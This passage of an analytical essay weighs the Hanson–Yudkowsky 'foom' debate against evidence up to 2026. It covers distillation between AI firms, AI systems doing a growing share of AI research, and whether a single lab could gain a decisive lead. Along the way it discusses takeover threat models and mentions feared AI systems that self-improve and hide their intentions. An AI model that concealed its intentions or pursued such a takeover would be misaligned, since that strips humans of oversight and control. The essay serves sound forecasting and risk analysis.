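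Hanson restated his forecast in a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length. He expected the next economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the economy might double every few months or faster. This was milder than his 2008 forecast of doubling every week to every month. He also wrote that the new chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would improve themselves, have very broad abilities, act as full agents and hide their intentions.

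By 2026 that contrast had weakened, because developers were using AI systems as agents that carry out long research tasks. The evidence also makes it hard to defend Hanson's 2017 estimate that human-level AI might be centuries away. His 2023 range is wide enough to include a transition in the next decade.

Yudkowsky's case that AI is dangerous had come to depend less on foom. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critic named Collier objected that the book relied on an intelligence explosion without explaining why one would happen. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is at least somewhat likely, but that the book's main arguments would still apply if AI improved fairly slowly. If so, evidence against a fast, local takeoff would count against his position in the 2008 debate but do little to reduce his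 fear of AI.

### How ability spreads between companies

Rivals can catch up through published papers and code, and also through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three American security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that, according to one American official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

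Distillation partly supports both men's predictions. The new AI learns for itself from examples, as Yudkowsky expected, but the examples are another AI's answers in ordinary text or code. The new AI does not need the other's design or weights. As Hanson predicted, rivals acquire abilities that they did not develop themselves. Yudkowsky inferred too quickly that gains would stay local, since an AI can learn a lot from another's output.

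This kind of leak requires access to the stronger model. Rivals can learn from a model sold to the public, so a company can prevent this by keeping its best model for its own researchers, as Hanson's UberTool Corp planned to do with its tools. In 2008 Hanson expected the revenue from selling emulations to be irresistible, and AI companies have so far earned their money by selling access. Progress could therefore become more local if using the best model for research became more valuable than selling access to it.

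Even if rivals stay close today, one could gain a large lead later. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and a company's research becomes ten times as fast once its AI reaches a certain level. By the time the second company reaches that level, the first will have made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace, without any new secrecy. The evidence up to 2026 counts heavily against the idea that one small, obscure project would gain a lead while human researchers were still building up AI, but it bears much less on what happens once AIs do most of the research.

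### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

AI can do a larger share of the work without making progress faster. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that the same researchers would make 20% less progress this year than last. If AI makes them 25% more productive, progress continues at last year's rate, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

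Estimates of how much AI helps researchers also depend on which part of their work is counted. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the speed-up at only 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. The lower figure is plausible if AI saves much more time on writing code than on choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to begin when an AI could do AI theory for itself. An AI that completes assigned tasks while people choose the direction has not reached that point.

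People far beyond the readers of Overcoming Bias now worry about an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes a warning from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and from scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, that automating AI research could trigger one. They urged governments to act. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) is sceptical, and its introduction uses "FOOM" for a takeoff in AI capabilities in general. In 2008 Yudkowsky had meant one system becoming far smarter than anything else around. An argument about "foom" in the newer sense may be only about speed, and Hanson's own forecast of speed was already drastic.

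### Claims about a stage not yet reached

Steady progress up to 2026 is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it may seem, because he never thought a weak self-modifying program would take off. He also allowed that AI might rise fairly smoothly to the human level, though he considered this less likely than a takeoff. Language models have developed more like this than in the way he favoured, which counts somewhat against his view of how AI would reach that level but does not show what happens beyond it.

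Hanson's larger forecasts are equally untested. The world economy has not begun to double in weeks or months, and no society of emulations or AIs yet exists to show whether it would respect human property. Hanson's estimate of less than 1% and Yudkowsky's of more than 70% are for an event that could still happen this century.

If AI takes over most AI research, the two views should finally predict different things. On Hanson's view, the leading companies should speed up at roughly the same rate, because they use similar designs and learn from one another's results. On Yudkowsky's view, the first company to reach that point should pull away from the second within weeks or months. Public rankings may be too slow or incomplete to show which is happening, because a company that was pulling away would have good reason not to release its best model.
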